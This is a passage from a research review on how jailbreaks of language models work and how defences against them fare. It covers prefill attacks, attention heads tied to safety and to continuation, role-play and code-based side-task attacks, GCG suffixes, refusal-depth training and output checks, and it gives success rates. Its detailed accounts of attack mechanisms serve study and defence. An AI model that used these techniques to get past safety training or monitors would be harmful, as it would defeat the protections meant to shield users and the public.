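| Random heads removed | 15.6% | 25% | 58% |

The two kinds of head have opposite effects, and removing random heads does almost nothing. Part of this pattern follows from the definitions, since the researchers labeled the heads by the effect of removing them. The amplification results are a more independent check.

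The largest effects come from making the heads much stronger than normal. When Deng and colleagues removed the three continuation heads, the attack kept at least 70% of its successes on every dataset. So either most of the attack's effect in the ordinary model must come through other components, or other components can take over when these heads are removed. Removing the three safety heads doubled the success rate on AdvBench, but two-thirds of the attacks still failed.

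#### Different roles in Llama and Qwen

Deng and colleagues adapted the reversed-reply test to find out what the safety heads do. They asked each model whether a request was harmful while changing the strength of its safety heads. The table gives the share of AdvBench requests that the model identified as harmful.

| Strength of safety heads | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
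| Removed | 51.5% | 97.1% |
| Normal | 89.0% | 97.1% |
| Three times normal | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Five times normal | 96.2% | 44.6% |

Llama needed its safety heads to recognize many of the harmful requests. Strengthening these heads raised the share of harmless requests that it labeled harmful only from 0.2% to 2.0%, so they weren't simply making it answer "yes" to everything.

Removing Qwen's safety heads did not affect its recognition of harm, although the heads did affect its refusals. Deng and colleagues conclude that the heads mainly control refusal in this model, and that at high strength the tendency to refuse interferes with the yes-or-no answer. The removal result supports this better than the drop at high strength, which could also mean the change damaged the model's ability to do the task.

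#### Steering with both kinds of head

The researchers used the heads to build a steering method called Head Competition Steering. For each new token, the model runs three times: normally, with stronger safety heads, and with stronger continuation heads. The method then combines the raw token scores, or logits, from the three runs:

$$z=z_{\mathrm{base}}+\alpha\,(z_{\mathrm{safety}}-z_{\mathrm{continuation}})$$

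If strengthening the safety heads raises the score of "sorry" and strengthening the continuation heads lowers it, the formula raises that score further. Running the model three times per token takes a lot of computation, so Deng and colleagues also trained a copy of each model to reproduce the steered outputs in a single run. They trained on AdvBench and tested on the two other sets of requests. The table compares both versions with ordinary safety fine-tuning. MMLU is the general knowledge test, and IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions.

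| Model and method | JailbreakBench attacks | MaliciousInstruct attacks | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 26% | 58% | 47.1% | 31.6% |
| With fine-tuning | 8% | 10% | 44.2% | 26.3% |
| With steering | 11% | 10% | 48.1% | 29.8% |
| Trained on steered outputs | 9% | 12% | 47.7% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36% | 68% | 74.1% | 72.5% |
| With fine-tuning | 18% | 11% | 70.6% | 59.2% |
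| With steering | 9% | 7% | 71.8% | 61.6% |
| Trained on steered outputs | 8% | 5% | 74.1% | 71.9% |

Applying the same formula to random heads barely reduced the attack's success, which is good evidence that the choice of heads matters. On Llama, steering stopped about as many attacks as fine-tuning did and reduced the model's abilities less. On Qwen it stopped more attacks, but instruction following fell by almost 11 percentage points. Training on the steered outputs avoided nearly all of that loss.

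Deng and colleagues chose the steering strength by trying four values of $\alpha$ on the same two sets of requests they used for the final results, so the success rates are probably a little optimistic. They didn't report how often the steered models refused harmless requests. MMLU and IFEval could miss frequent refusals of this kind, since few of their questions resemble anything a model would refuse.

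All of these experiments used two 7-billion-parameter models and stopped each reply after 32 tokens. That is long enough to see whether a model starts to comply but too short for most complete answers, so a reply that would have turned back to a refusal at the fortieth token could count as a success.

### Prefill as ordinary text prediction

In a single-author paper, the independent researcher Kwon studied a similar attack and came to a different conclusion. In the main experiments, which used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a short agreeable prefill cut the model's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A probe at the last token of the prompt gave an average harm score of 0.975 for the harmful requests the model accepted with the prefill, 0.966 for those it refused without the prefill, and 0.055 for harmless requests.

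The harm representation at the prompt had to survive. Each token in these models can draw only on earlier tokens, so text added to the reply can't change the activations already computed for the prompt. The measurement also shows that the representation was strong to begin with. The model complied even though its activations clearly distinguished these requests from harmless ones.

#### Restoring the harm signal

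Kwon then added the harm direction to the activations in the reply. At one of the middle layers, this raised refusals to 48%, while random changes of the same size raised them to 14% on average. The harm direction therefore affects refusal, although some of the increase comes from the disturbance itself.

To find out where the signal mattered, Kwon repeated the test on different parts of a 22-token stretch, consisting of the prefill and the next 18 tokens:

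| Where Kwon added the harm signal | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| First token only | 9% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole stretch | 41% |

This fits shallow refusal, though the critical stretch is longer than one token. But only the first half includes the prefill, and in a further test, adding the signal only to the newly generated tokens produced at most 3% refusals. The difference between the halves may therefore come more from changing the prefill's activations than from acting early in the reply. The second half also begins after the model has started to comply, and leaves little room for a refusal within the 22 tokens.

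In a stronger intervention, Kwon calculated the difference in average early-reply activations between ordinary refusals and prefilled replies, then added the whole difference, not just the harm direction, to new prefilled replies. This raised refusals from about 0% to 74% on requests Kwon hadn't used to calculate the difference. A random change of the same size had no effect. On harmless requests with the same prefill, refusals rose only from 12% to 18%, so the intervention was fairly selective.

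#### The test on a base model

Kwon's next experiment stopped early tokens in the reply from attending to the prefill. As a control, Kwon blocked the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the prefill raised refusals from 3% to 24% and cut the share of replies with harmful content from 51% to 18%. The control left both figures almost unchanged.

The Qwen2.5-1.5B base model depended on the prefill in the same way, even though base models have no refusal training for a prefill to suppress. Blocking attention to the prefill reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. On the 7B base model, blocking reduced it from 68% to 30%, while the control reduced it only to 66%.

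Kwon concludes that a prefill works mainly through ordinary text prediction. In the library example, the words "In the last chapter, Jane" would help any model continue with the ending, even one trained to keep endings secret. The chat model differed from the base model mostly in what happened after Kwon weakened the prefill's influence. The share of the freed probability that went to refusal words was about eight times as large in the chat model as in the base model.

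The evidence for the detailed mechanism comes mostly from two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini. The basic pattern of strong harm representation and weak refusal also appeared in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, but blocking attention didn't clearly restore refusals in the 7B chat model. Kwon measured refusal by searching for set phrases, which can miscount. However, in a manual check of 48 prefilled replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B that contained no such phrase, 45 had harmful content.

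### Contest or continuation?

Deng and colleagues describe prefill as a contest between safety and continuation, while Kwon describes it as ordinary continuation with a small amount of safety training on top. The two accounts conflict only if "contest" means that one side switches off the other.

Suppose the library assistant's reply already contains "In the last chapter, Jane". The continuation heads might reduce the output of the safety heads, making the assistant less likely to refuse. Or the safety heads might promote refusal as strongly as before, but the next words of the ending have become so likely that the assistant writes them anyway. In either case, strengthening the safety heads would increase refusals and strengthening the continuation heads would reduce them, so Deng and colleagues' results don't show which is happening.

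Kwon's base-model experiment favors the second possibility, since the prefill has a strong effect even in a model with no refusal training. But in a chat model, the prefill could have this ordinary effect and also actively suppress refusal. Kwon acknowledges that the experiments don't fully separate the two. A more direct test would measure the output of the safety heads with and without the prefill. Researchers could also check whether the continuation heads have the same effect in the base version of Llama 2.

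The studies also seem to disagree about whether individual heads matter. Kwon removed each of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B in turn, and refusals never fell. Deng and colleagues removed one safety head from Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the prefill's success on AdvBench rose from 16.0% to 20.8%. The results probably differ because Qwen was already refusing every request, so a small shift towards compliance might not have changed any reply. The prefill attack on Llama already worked some of the time, so a small shift could make it succeed more often.

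### Does attention literally shift?

In *Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Large Language Models via Attention Shifting* (2025), Du, Mo and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 conversations that moved over five turns from harmless questions to a harmful one. Twenty-two of them jailbroke the model. The researchers measured the attention weights from each final reply to the earlier text, averaging them across all 32 layers and the 32 heads in each layer.

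In the successful conversations, the model gave significantly less attention to the final harmful question ($p\approx4\times10^{-7}$). Du and colleagues suggest that a model trained against harmful keywords fails to recognize a harmful request when its attention to those words falls below some threshold.

The measurements can't establish that cause, because the researchers took them while the model was writing its reply. A refusal often refers to the request, as in "I can't tell you how *Jane Eyre* ends", and the model may attend more to the question while writing those words. The difference in attention could therefore result from refusing.

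Du and colleagues' worked example has another problem. It compares the final question on its own with the same question at the end of a conversation. In the conversation, attention fell from 11% to 2% for the word "heirloom" and from 7% to 3% for "heist". But attention weights add up to a fixed total, so a longer text leaves less for each word. Attention to the harmless "Christmas-themed" also fell, from 8% to 2%, so the extra text seems to have diluted attention to the whole question.

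#### Measuring influence as well as attention

A high attention weight doesn't guarantee a large effect, since the token may contribute very little information. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, used a measure that accounts for both. Let $Y$ be the total output of an attention layer at the last token before the reply, and $Y_T$ the part that comes from a piece of text $T$. The *dominance* of $T$ is

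$$D_T=\frac{\langle Y_T,Y\rangle}{\|Y\|^2}$$

The dominance values for all parts of the prompt add up to 1. If a harmful request's value falls towards zero, the request contributes almost nothing to the attention output at that point.

Ben-Tov and colleagues studied suffixes produced by GCG, the automated string search, mainly on Gemma-2-2B. They took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens just before the reply, and almost all of the attacks failed. They then copied the attention outputs at those few tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, and most of the failed attacks succeeded.

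GCG suffixes also had very high dominance, while the contribution of the harmful request almost disappeared. The suffixes that worked on the most requests had the strongest effect. In this attack, attention does shift away from the request, and the experiments show that the shift matters.

The researchers compared these suffixes with several kinds of ordinary text, including a hand-written jailbreak that demands an agreeable opening. The comparison included no side tasks. The GCG suffixes were more than 1.5 times as dominant as any of the ordinary text. This result gives little reason to expect the same shift from a half-finished study guide, because a search that directly optimizes a string can find effects that readable text rarely produces.

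### Attacks that change the prompt

A prefill does not change the activations for the prompt, but a side task or a role-play scenario can. Kwon argues that such attacks may weaken the harm representation, but infers this from other work and the design of the attacks rather than testing it directly in the main experiments.

Chowdhury and colleagues provide some evidence from role play. They put harmful requests into four scenarios, including a military intelligence task and a historical analysis, and tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each harmful request, they wrote a harmless one on the same topic. In the library version, one prompt might ask the retired professor how *Jane Eyre* ends and the other how it begins.

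The researchers measured the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests, first without the scenario ($r$) and then with it ($\delta$). They scored how much of the original difference remained:

$$\rho=\frac{\langle\delta,r\rangle}{\|r\|^2}$$

A score of 1 means the difference is as strong in its original direction as before, and 0 means none of it remains in that direction. The table gives the score ranges in the later layers on AdvBench for the three models that had enough refusals to compare.

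| Where measured | Role play removed the refusal | Model still refused |
|---|---|---|
| At the request | 0.75–0.80 | Not given as a range |
| At the start of the reply | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |

Most of the difference remained at the request itself, so the models still detected harm during role play. Much less of it remained at the start of the reply. Chowdhury and colleagues call this *safety-relay attenuation*, meaning that information about harm is present but has less influence on the response.

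The last column complicates that account, because even when the models still refused, the score at the start of the reply was only about 0.3. Most of the weakening therefore happened in failed attacks too. Part of it may reflect the added text between the request and the reply. The further drop from about 0.3 to about 0.1 is more closely connected with success, but it is an average over groups of requests and doesn't show how strong the signal was for any single request.

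The researchers also changed the activations at the start of the reply. Reversing the effect of role play restored refusals to as much as 100%, so these activations clearly affect the outcome. But they chose the best settings on the same requests they used to measure the effect. In a later test on separate requests, steering against the scenario's effect also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B and 87.4 on Gemma-2-9B, so the added refusals don't show that steering specifically restored the models' recognition of harm.

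#### The task inside a role-play prompt

Chowdhury and colleagues divided their role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario, and a final part that sets the task, rules and output format, then tested every combination. Averaged over the four models, adding the scenario to the final part raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the final part to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to a prompt that already had the other two parts raised it by only 12.4.

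This suggests that some prompts classed as role play succeed in large part because of the task they set. The persona could add less because the other two parts already worked often, and the final part combines several elements. Still, the test separates the persona from its task, which the collections of user prompts couldn't do.

The scenario influenced the model partly through a few attention heads. When the researchers replaced the outputs of three heads in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B with their outputs from the same prompt without the scenario, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points. They suspected that these heads distinguish carrying out an activity from analyzing it, but switching between wordings of the analysis instruction also had an effect, so the heads' exact function is uncertain.

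#### Different jailbreaks, different changes

A single explanation may not cover every attack. LOCA, a method by Kumar and Ahuja, looks for the smallest set of changes that will make a model refuse one particular jailbreak. It uses a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into patterns that people can try to interpret. It then changes one pattern at one token, recalculates which change would help most, and repeats. On a Llama chat model, LOCA needed about six changes on average, while two earlier methods usually failed even with 20.

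In one of Kumar and Ahuja's examples, which used a "developer mode" prompt, two changes in a middle layer restored the refusal. One strengthened a pattern associated with harmful requests, and the other weakened one associated with harmless requests for code. They infer that the jailbreak had both suppressed the sign of harm and made the request look like ordinary programming.

This is close to what we would expect from diversion on a code task, but it comes from one prompt, and the names of the patterns are interpretations. Kumar and Ahuja found the same jailbreak harder to explain at an earlier layer, where one change restored refusal by strengthening a pattern associated with harmless questions. Their main measure of success was only whether the reply began with the same token as the original refusal.

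Testing diversion on a side task would require the same kind of matched comparison that Chowdhury and colleagues used for role play. A researcher could give the library assistant one study guide that stops before the ending and another that stops before a permitted chapter, then compare the activations at the fragment and at the start of the reply. The imaginary program would need a separate test because it reduces the question to a title and a description of what to print, so the prompt itself might contain only a weak sign that the question is prohibited.

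## Defences in trials and in products

A defence can also test an explanation of why an attack works. If the defence removes the supposed cause and the attack still succeeds, that is evidence against the explanation.

### Teaching a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues wrote training examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then refuses. In the library version, a reply might read "In the last chapter, Jane I can't give away endings." People would rarely write such an incoherent training example, which is partly why ordinary refusal training doesn't cover this situation.

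The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 triplets, each with a harmful request $x$, a harmful reply $h$ and a refusal $r$. They mixed these with harmless instructions $x'$ and the model's own earlier answers $y'$, to preserve its normal behavior. Training minimized

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\right]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\right]$$

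with $\alpha=0.2$. The number of harmful tokens before the refusal, $k$, was zero half the time and otherwise anywhere from 1 to 100.

The success rate of a five-token prefill fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of a 40-token prefill from 57.0% to 4.5%. GCG's success rate on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. General helpfulness fell only slightly. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

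So shallow refusal passes this test for short prefills, but longer ones are harder to resist. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) used a deliberately misaligned GPT model to write long harmful replies, then prefilled other models' replies with the first 500 tokens. Gemma-2-9B almost never refused within the next 50 tokens. A version retrained with Qi and colleagues' method refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. This improvement was fragile. After only 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions, refusals following a 100-token prefill dropped from 90% to 10%.

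Some attempts to deepen refusal are less effective. With the method in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, prefill attacks still succeeded on 44.5% of 384 requests to Qwen-3-8B, compared with 47.4% for the uncompromised model.

### Does turning back stop a code task?

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that comes close to testing whether side tasks depend on shallow refusal. They fine-tuned four models on refusals that start at the first token. They also trained a second version of each with added recovery examples, in which the refusal comes after 20 to 25 harmful tokens. They tested both versions with prefill and with CodeAttack, which they treat as outside the training distribution.

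| Model | Attack | Original | Refusal training | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Prefill | 86.8% | 82.7% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | CodeAttack | 87.1% | 58.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | Prefill | 30.1% | 64.5% | 0.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | CodeAttack | 49.0% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Prefill | 95.8% | 91.0% | 0.6% |
| Mistral 7B | CodeAttack | 86.5% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| Gemma 7B | Prefill | 17.5% | 10.0% | 0.2% |
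| Gemma 7B | CodeAttack | 89.6% | 73.9% | 73.9% |

The recovery examples nearly eliminated successful prefill attacks on all four models but did little against CodeAttack. Compared with refusal training alone, they lowered CodeAttack's success rate by 12 percentage points on Llama 3, raised it by 15 on Mistral and made no difference on Gemma. On Llama 2, refusal training alone had already almost stopped the attack.

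This is fairly strong evidence that models' inability to stop partway through a harmful answer is not the main reason CodeAttack works. However, the models learned to stop in ordinary prose, and they may not have learned to do so in the middle of a program. In that case, shallow refusal would still contribute to the attack's success, and mismatched generalization would explain why the training didn't carry over to code.

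#### Training without the usual refusal signal

Xie and colleagues' own method, DeepRefusal, makes refusal harder during training. It removes the refusal direction from the model's activations at randomly chosen layers and tokens, so the model has to learn to refuse without its usual signal. If $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the change to an activation $h$ is

$$h'=h-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}h$$

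The full method combines this with the recovery examples. The researchers also tested the parts separately on Llama 3 8B:

| Training | Prefill | CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 82.7% | 58.8% |
| With recovery examples | 3.0% | 46.7% |
| With the refusal direction removed | 83.7% | 5.2% |
| With both | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Training on recovery examples stops prefill attacks but leaves CodeAttack working about half the time, while training with the refusal direction removed does almost exactly the reverse. On this model, at least, the two attacks exploit different weaknesses. CodeAttack seems to depend on keeping the refusal signal weak, and training without that signal would prepare a model for this. But the result can't show why the signal is weak. The model may have failed to recognize the harm, which is the diversion explanation, or it may have recognized the harm and still not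 refused, as Chowdhury and colleagues found with role play.

The full method also reduced CodeAttack's success rate to zero on Llama 2 and Gemma, but only to 73.5% on Mistral. The paper doesn't explain why Mistral differs, and the difference is a reason to be cautious about generalising from the Llama 3 results.

A model that refuses everything would also score well on these tests, so it matters whether the method makes the model refuse harmless requests or become less capable. With the full method, Llama 3 refused 28.5% of 200 harmless requests chosen to look harmful, compared with 20.0% with recovery examples alone. Ordinary refusal training raised this to 39.5% and still let most CodeAttack prompts through, so a general readiness to refuse doesn't explain DeepRefusal's success. The full method barely changed Llama 3's general knowledge score, but its score on school mathematics problems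 fell from 75.4% to 72.4%, and its rating on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 6.9 to 5.9.

(The paper reports a much larger loss in mathematics, to 42.8%, for a rival method called CircuitBreaker on Llama 3. Both the mathematics and the general knowledge scores in that row are identical to those for CircuitBreaker on Mistral, so this may be a copying error.)

### Refusing at every position

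In a recovery example, the switch from harm to refusal happens once. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, added an objective that trains the switch at every position in a harmful reply $\hat r$ to a request $q$:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat r|}\log P_\theta(\text{sorry}\mid q,\hat r_{<t})$$

Whatever part of the harmful reply the model has in front of it, training raises the probability that the next word is "sorry".

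The researchers' tests included CodeAttack and a text-continuation attack, which removes the markers between turns and rewrites the question as a statement for the model to complete. They used 200 harmful questions for each of these two attacks and graded the replies by hand. A chat user can't remove the markers, so the continuation attack is closer to prefill than to pasting half a study guide into a chat window. Still, this is one of the few tests of a defence against plain continuation.

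On Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the training cut the success rate of CodeAttack from 80.5% to 5.5% and that of the text-completion attack from 90.0% to 5.5%. The model's scores fell by 2.6 points on mathematics, 0.8 on general knowledge and 3.5 on AlpacaEval. Few questions in those tests resemble harmful requests, so the scores probably wouldn't show whether the model had begun refusing more harmless requests.

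The researchers also compared methods on the base version of the 70B model. After ordinary safety training, CodeAttack succeeded 86.0% of the time and text completion 95.0%. Recovery examples like Qi and colleagues', which teach the model to turn back, again helped much more against text completion than against CodeAttack. They reduced text completion's success rate to 25.0%, but no earlier method brought CodeAttack's below 73.0%. The new method reduced CodeAttack's rate to 4.0% and text completion's to 21.5%.

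Yuan and colleagues offer two explanations for why training at every position works on code when single recovery examples mostly don't. They emphasize the number of switches the model practices, and they add that a prompt may not contain enough information to justify a refusal. When the library assistant reads the imaginary program, it may have little sign of what the output will reveal. Once it has written half the output, it can see where the rest is heading. A model that can refuse only at the start can't use that evidence, and models refuse almost entirely at the start. Across six attacks, 478 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 480 refusals began within the first five tokens.

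### Adding side tasks to refusal training

Ren and colleagues concluded that refusal training generalizes poorly to code. The obvious remedy is to train on the missing formats. Liang and colleagues tried this with code and got a partial improvement. In *Cross-Task Defense*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried it with five document-processing tasks: summarizing, translating, judging sentiment, correcting capitalization, and deciding whether one sentence follows another.

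Researchers paired harmful documents with refusals and mixed these examples with 20,000 harmless instructions. They trained two small models, Llama 1 and Llama 2, on one task at a time and tested each on the four other tasks. They measured the share of harmful documents the model still processed, so a lower figure means a better defence.

| Task in the refusal training | Llama 2, 10 examples | Llama 2, 500 examples |
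|---|---|---|
| Summarizing | 93.5% | 38.0% |
| Translating | 93.0% | 54.3% |
| Judging sentiment | 94.3% | 54.8% |
| Correcting capitals | 93.8% | 59.5% |
| Sentence order | 97.3% | 62.3% |

Training on 500 summarizing examples protected the model against well over half of the harmful documents in the other tasks, whereas strict mismatched generalization would predict little change on tasks outside the training data. The model evidently learned something about harmful documents as well as summaries. Including a task in the training data also wasn't enough to ensure refusal on that task. After Fu and colleagues trained a model to refuse to correct the capitals in harmful documents, it still corrected them about 70% of the time.

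Spreading the same number of examples over all five tasks worked better. With 500 examples, Llama 2 corrected the capitals in 30% of harmful documents, down from 75%.

The training's effect on harmless requests depended heavily on the model. After 500 summarizing examples, Llama 2 still summarized 93% of harmless documents similar to the training data and 97% of ordinary news articles. Llama 1 did nearly as well with summarizing examples alone, but with the mixed examples it summarized only 29% of the news articles. It had apparently learned to refuse documents, which would make a summarizing tool useless even if it blocked attacks.

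In these tasks, the model transforms text that the user already has, so the results provide little evidence about tasks where the model must supply the content. But the results suggest that developers don't need a refusal example for every wrapper, as long as training covers several wrappers and includes enough harmless examples of the same kind.

### Reasoning about the rules before answering

Some developers train models to reason about written safety rules before answering, an approach called deliberative alignment. This should help if side tasks work by distracting the model from whether to refuse, because it makes the model consider that question explicitly.

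Xu and colleagues hypothesise that this training is one reason for the low attack success rates on OpenAI's o1-mini, along with extensive adversarial testing and several layers of safeguards. There is no version of o1-mini without the training for comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had average attack success rates within seven percentage points of o1-mini's 16.8%, although the training is not listed among their methods.

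Some attacks also succeeded against o1-mini far more often than the averages suggest. ReNeLLM succeeded on 68.5% of requests, ActorBreaker on 53% and CodeAttack on 33%, while the ten other attacks averaged about 6%. ReNeLLM and CodeAttack both disguise the request as a side task, and o1-mini was much less robust to them than to ciphers, persuasion or automated searches.

Struppek and colleagues tested the role of reasoning more directly in an experiment with gpt-oss-120b. Skipping the model's reasoning removed nearly all of its resistance to prefill, so reasoning can be essential to a refusal, but the result doesn't establish that it detects side tasks.

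Reasoning about safety is also of limited use if it comes too late. In the Qwen-3-8B tests in *Rethinking Deep Alignment*, the baseline model explicitly discussed safety in 145 replies to prefilled requests, but 136 of those replies were harmful, and the discussion typically came after the harmful content. After retraining, the model discussed safety in 231 replies, of which 196 were safe.

A decision to refuse can be shallow even when the model reaches it by reasoning. *ShallowDefend* forces its models to decide to refuse, then prefills the first tokens of a harmful reply. Without the defence training, a few prefilled tokens removed most of the protection. Training made the decision much more durable on Llama but only slightly more so on Qwen3, and in every case the protection weakened as the prefill got longer.

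### Checking prompts and replies

A company can also leave the model unchanged and add a separate check on its prompts or replies. A check on the prompt has to work out what the request will lead to, so it faces the same difficulty as the model. Checking the finished reply is easier. The study guide, the imaginary program and the plain question look very different, but if any of them gets the library assistant to reveal the ending of *Jane Eyre*, the ending appears in the reply.

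Suppose the check reads only the reply $R$ and blocks it with probability $c(R)$. The chance that a jailbreak prompt $P_j$ delivers harmful content to the user is then

$$\sum_{R\ \text{harmful}}P(R\mid P_j)\,\bigl(1-c(R)\bigr)$$

The prompt affects which reply the model writes, but it doesn't appear in $c(R)$. If the check catches 95% of replies that reveal the ending, it reduces an attack's success rate from, say, 80% to 4%, however the attacker framed the request.

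#### How reply checks fail

The formula also shows that an attacker has to get the model to write a harmful reply that the check scores as harmless. The attacker can ask for the reply in code or cipher, as in Wei and colleagues' Base64 attack, or spread the answer over several replies that each reveal little. Giarrusso and colleagues similarly point out that the harm in a conversation may become explicit only after many innocent-looking turns, and that labels for harmful content give little warning of the steps that lead there.

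Some replies also mean nothing without the question. If a reader asks whether Jane marries a particular character and the assistant answers "Yes", a check given only the reply has nothing to detect. Including the prompt solves this but exposes the check to the prompt's framing again.

Products usually display a reply as the model writes it, so a check at the end may come after the user has read the answer. Checking repeatedly while the model writes makes a false alarm more likely. If each check independently had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless reply, 20 checks would interrupt about 18% of harmless replies.

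#### Checks that use the model's own activations

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Legilimens*, propose a check that takes little compute and needs no second language model. A small classifier uses activations that the chat model already computes. Activations at the first generated token can reflect the whole prompt, and those at the last can reflect both the prompt and the reply, so the classifier's work doesn't grow with the length of the text. Because the last token's activations can also reflect the prompt, this kind of reply check isn't strictly independent of how the request is framed.

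Zhang and colleagues check the reply while the model is still writing it. At regular intervals, their system makes a temporary copy of the unfinished reply and adds the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. In one version, the model continues the copy for up to 20 tokens, and the system stops the real reply if the continuation is a refusal. In the other, a classifier reads the model's activations at the marker.

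The activations separated harmful from harmless conversations poorly just after the prompt, but much better as the reply grew. This fits Yuan and colleagues' argument that a partly written answer provides evidence the prompt lacks. It also means a model can keep writing a harmful reply even after its activations contain the information needed to recognize it.

The table shows how three checks performed with Gemma-2-9B after a 500-token harmful prefill, and how often they interrupted harmless work. MMLU tests general knowledge, and HumanEval consists of programming problems.

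| Check | Prefills blocked | Harmless MMLU questions blocked | Harmless HumanEval problems blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, a separate safety classifier | 91–95% | 13.2% | 6.7% |
| Marker, then continuation | 79–94% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Marker, then classifier | 99.7–100% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The activation check took about 25 milliseconds, while a separate guard model could need nearly half a second on a 10,000-token reply. The check also cut the average success rate of four prompt-based attacks on this model (GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP) from above 50% to 2%. None of these is mainly a side task, so the result doesn't measure how well the check stops side-task attacks. The test counted an attack as stopped if any check along the way raised an alarm, even if some harmful text had already appeared.

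#### Five defences against two side-task attacks

Xu and colleagues give separate figures for side tasks. They tested five defences against CodeAttack and ReNeLLM on two older open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and reported how much each defence reduced the attacks' success. The table gives the remaining success rates, calculated from those reductions.

| Defence | CodeAttack, Mistral | CodeAttack, Llama 3 | ReNeLLM, Mistral | ReNeLLM, Llama 3 |
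|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 57.5% | 91% | 66% |
| SelfReminder (safety instruction in the system prompt) | 28.5% | 4% | 57% | 14% |
| Llama Guard (classifier on the prompt) | 3% | 4% | 37% | 48% |
| Hidden State Guard (classifier on activations for the prompt) | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| CircuitBreaker (fine-tuning that disrupts harmful activations) | 14.5% | 41% | 28.5% | 26% |
| Aligner (second model that rewrites the reply) | 30.5% | 39.5% | 62% | 27.5% |

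Aligner, the only defence that works on the reply, did poorly and was by far the slowest, adding about 30 seconds. This result doesn't fairly test the argument for checking replies, because Aligner tries to write a better reply rather than deciding whether to block it, and it can leave harmful content in place. A fair test would use a classifier that reads the finished reply and blocks it if it is harmful.

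Hidden State Guard's near-perfect results seem hard to reconcile with diversion, because if a side task hid the harm from the model, the model's activations shouldn't reveal the attack so clearly. But the classifier may have recognized the type of attack rather than the harm. Xu and colleagues found that successful prompts from the same attack cluster together in the activations, and CodeAttack uses one template. A guard that has learned the template might also block a harmless request to complete similar code. Their tests on mathematics and logic problems, where the guard reduced accuracy little or not at all, wouldn't reveal this.

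The same guard did much worse when the attack lacked a recognizable form. It stopped fewer than half of the successful attacks from ActorBreaker, which builds up gradually over several turns, and fewer than half of those that used another language. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that defences tested only against fixed attacks look stronger than they are. Every CodeAttack result above, including DeepRefusal's, may overstate the defence's strength for this reason.

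Two studies found similar success rates for CodeAttack against models with CircuitBreaker training. On Llama 3 8B, the attack still succeeded 41% of the time in Xu and colleagues' tests and 45.7% in Xie and colleagues'. On Mistral 7B, the figures were 14.5% and 15.4%. Such agreement is unusual in jailbreak research. The results suggest that a defence's effectiveness depends heavily on the model it protects.

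### What products do

Prefill is the easiest of these attacks for a company to remove, because it can stop accepting text in the assistant's turn, as Anthropic has done since Claude 4.6. In Zhang and colleagues' 2025 tests, Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token harmful prefill. Adding the assistant marker again raised refusals above 95%, even after a 500-token prefill, so the model could still refuse if prompted to reconsider.

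Other companies have allowed prefill. In 2026, Brůna and colleagues supplied openings to Gemini 3 Flash Preview and DeepSeek V4 Flash, often with success. No company can withdraw prefill from a model whose weights are public, and anyone who runs such a model can also leave out the classifiers.

Withdrawing prefill also doesn't stop the half-finished study guide attack, which arrives in the user's turn like any other message. To stop it, a product depends on the model's training and any checks around the model. Xu and colleagues list such checks among the safety measures for o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A test through a company's interface measures the model and these checks together, so CodeAttack's lower success on newer commercial models could reflect better refusal training, a filter that recognizes its template, or both.

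This makes a single figure for jailbreak resistance hard to use, including one in a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. Developers would need to report results for attacks that use side tasks separately. To isolate the effect of refusal training, they would also have to test the model with its classifiers switched off.

Kumar and Maple's 2026 experiment with GitHub Copilot has the opposite limitation: it tested a complete product, so it can't separate the effects of the parts. In the long coding project, a check on the finished text would have covered all 816 prohibited answers, which were written as readable example data. Either Copilot didn't run such a check on its agent's output, or the check let the answers through, perhaps because they looked like legitimate material for a safety test.
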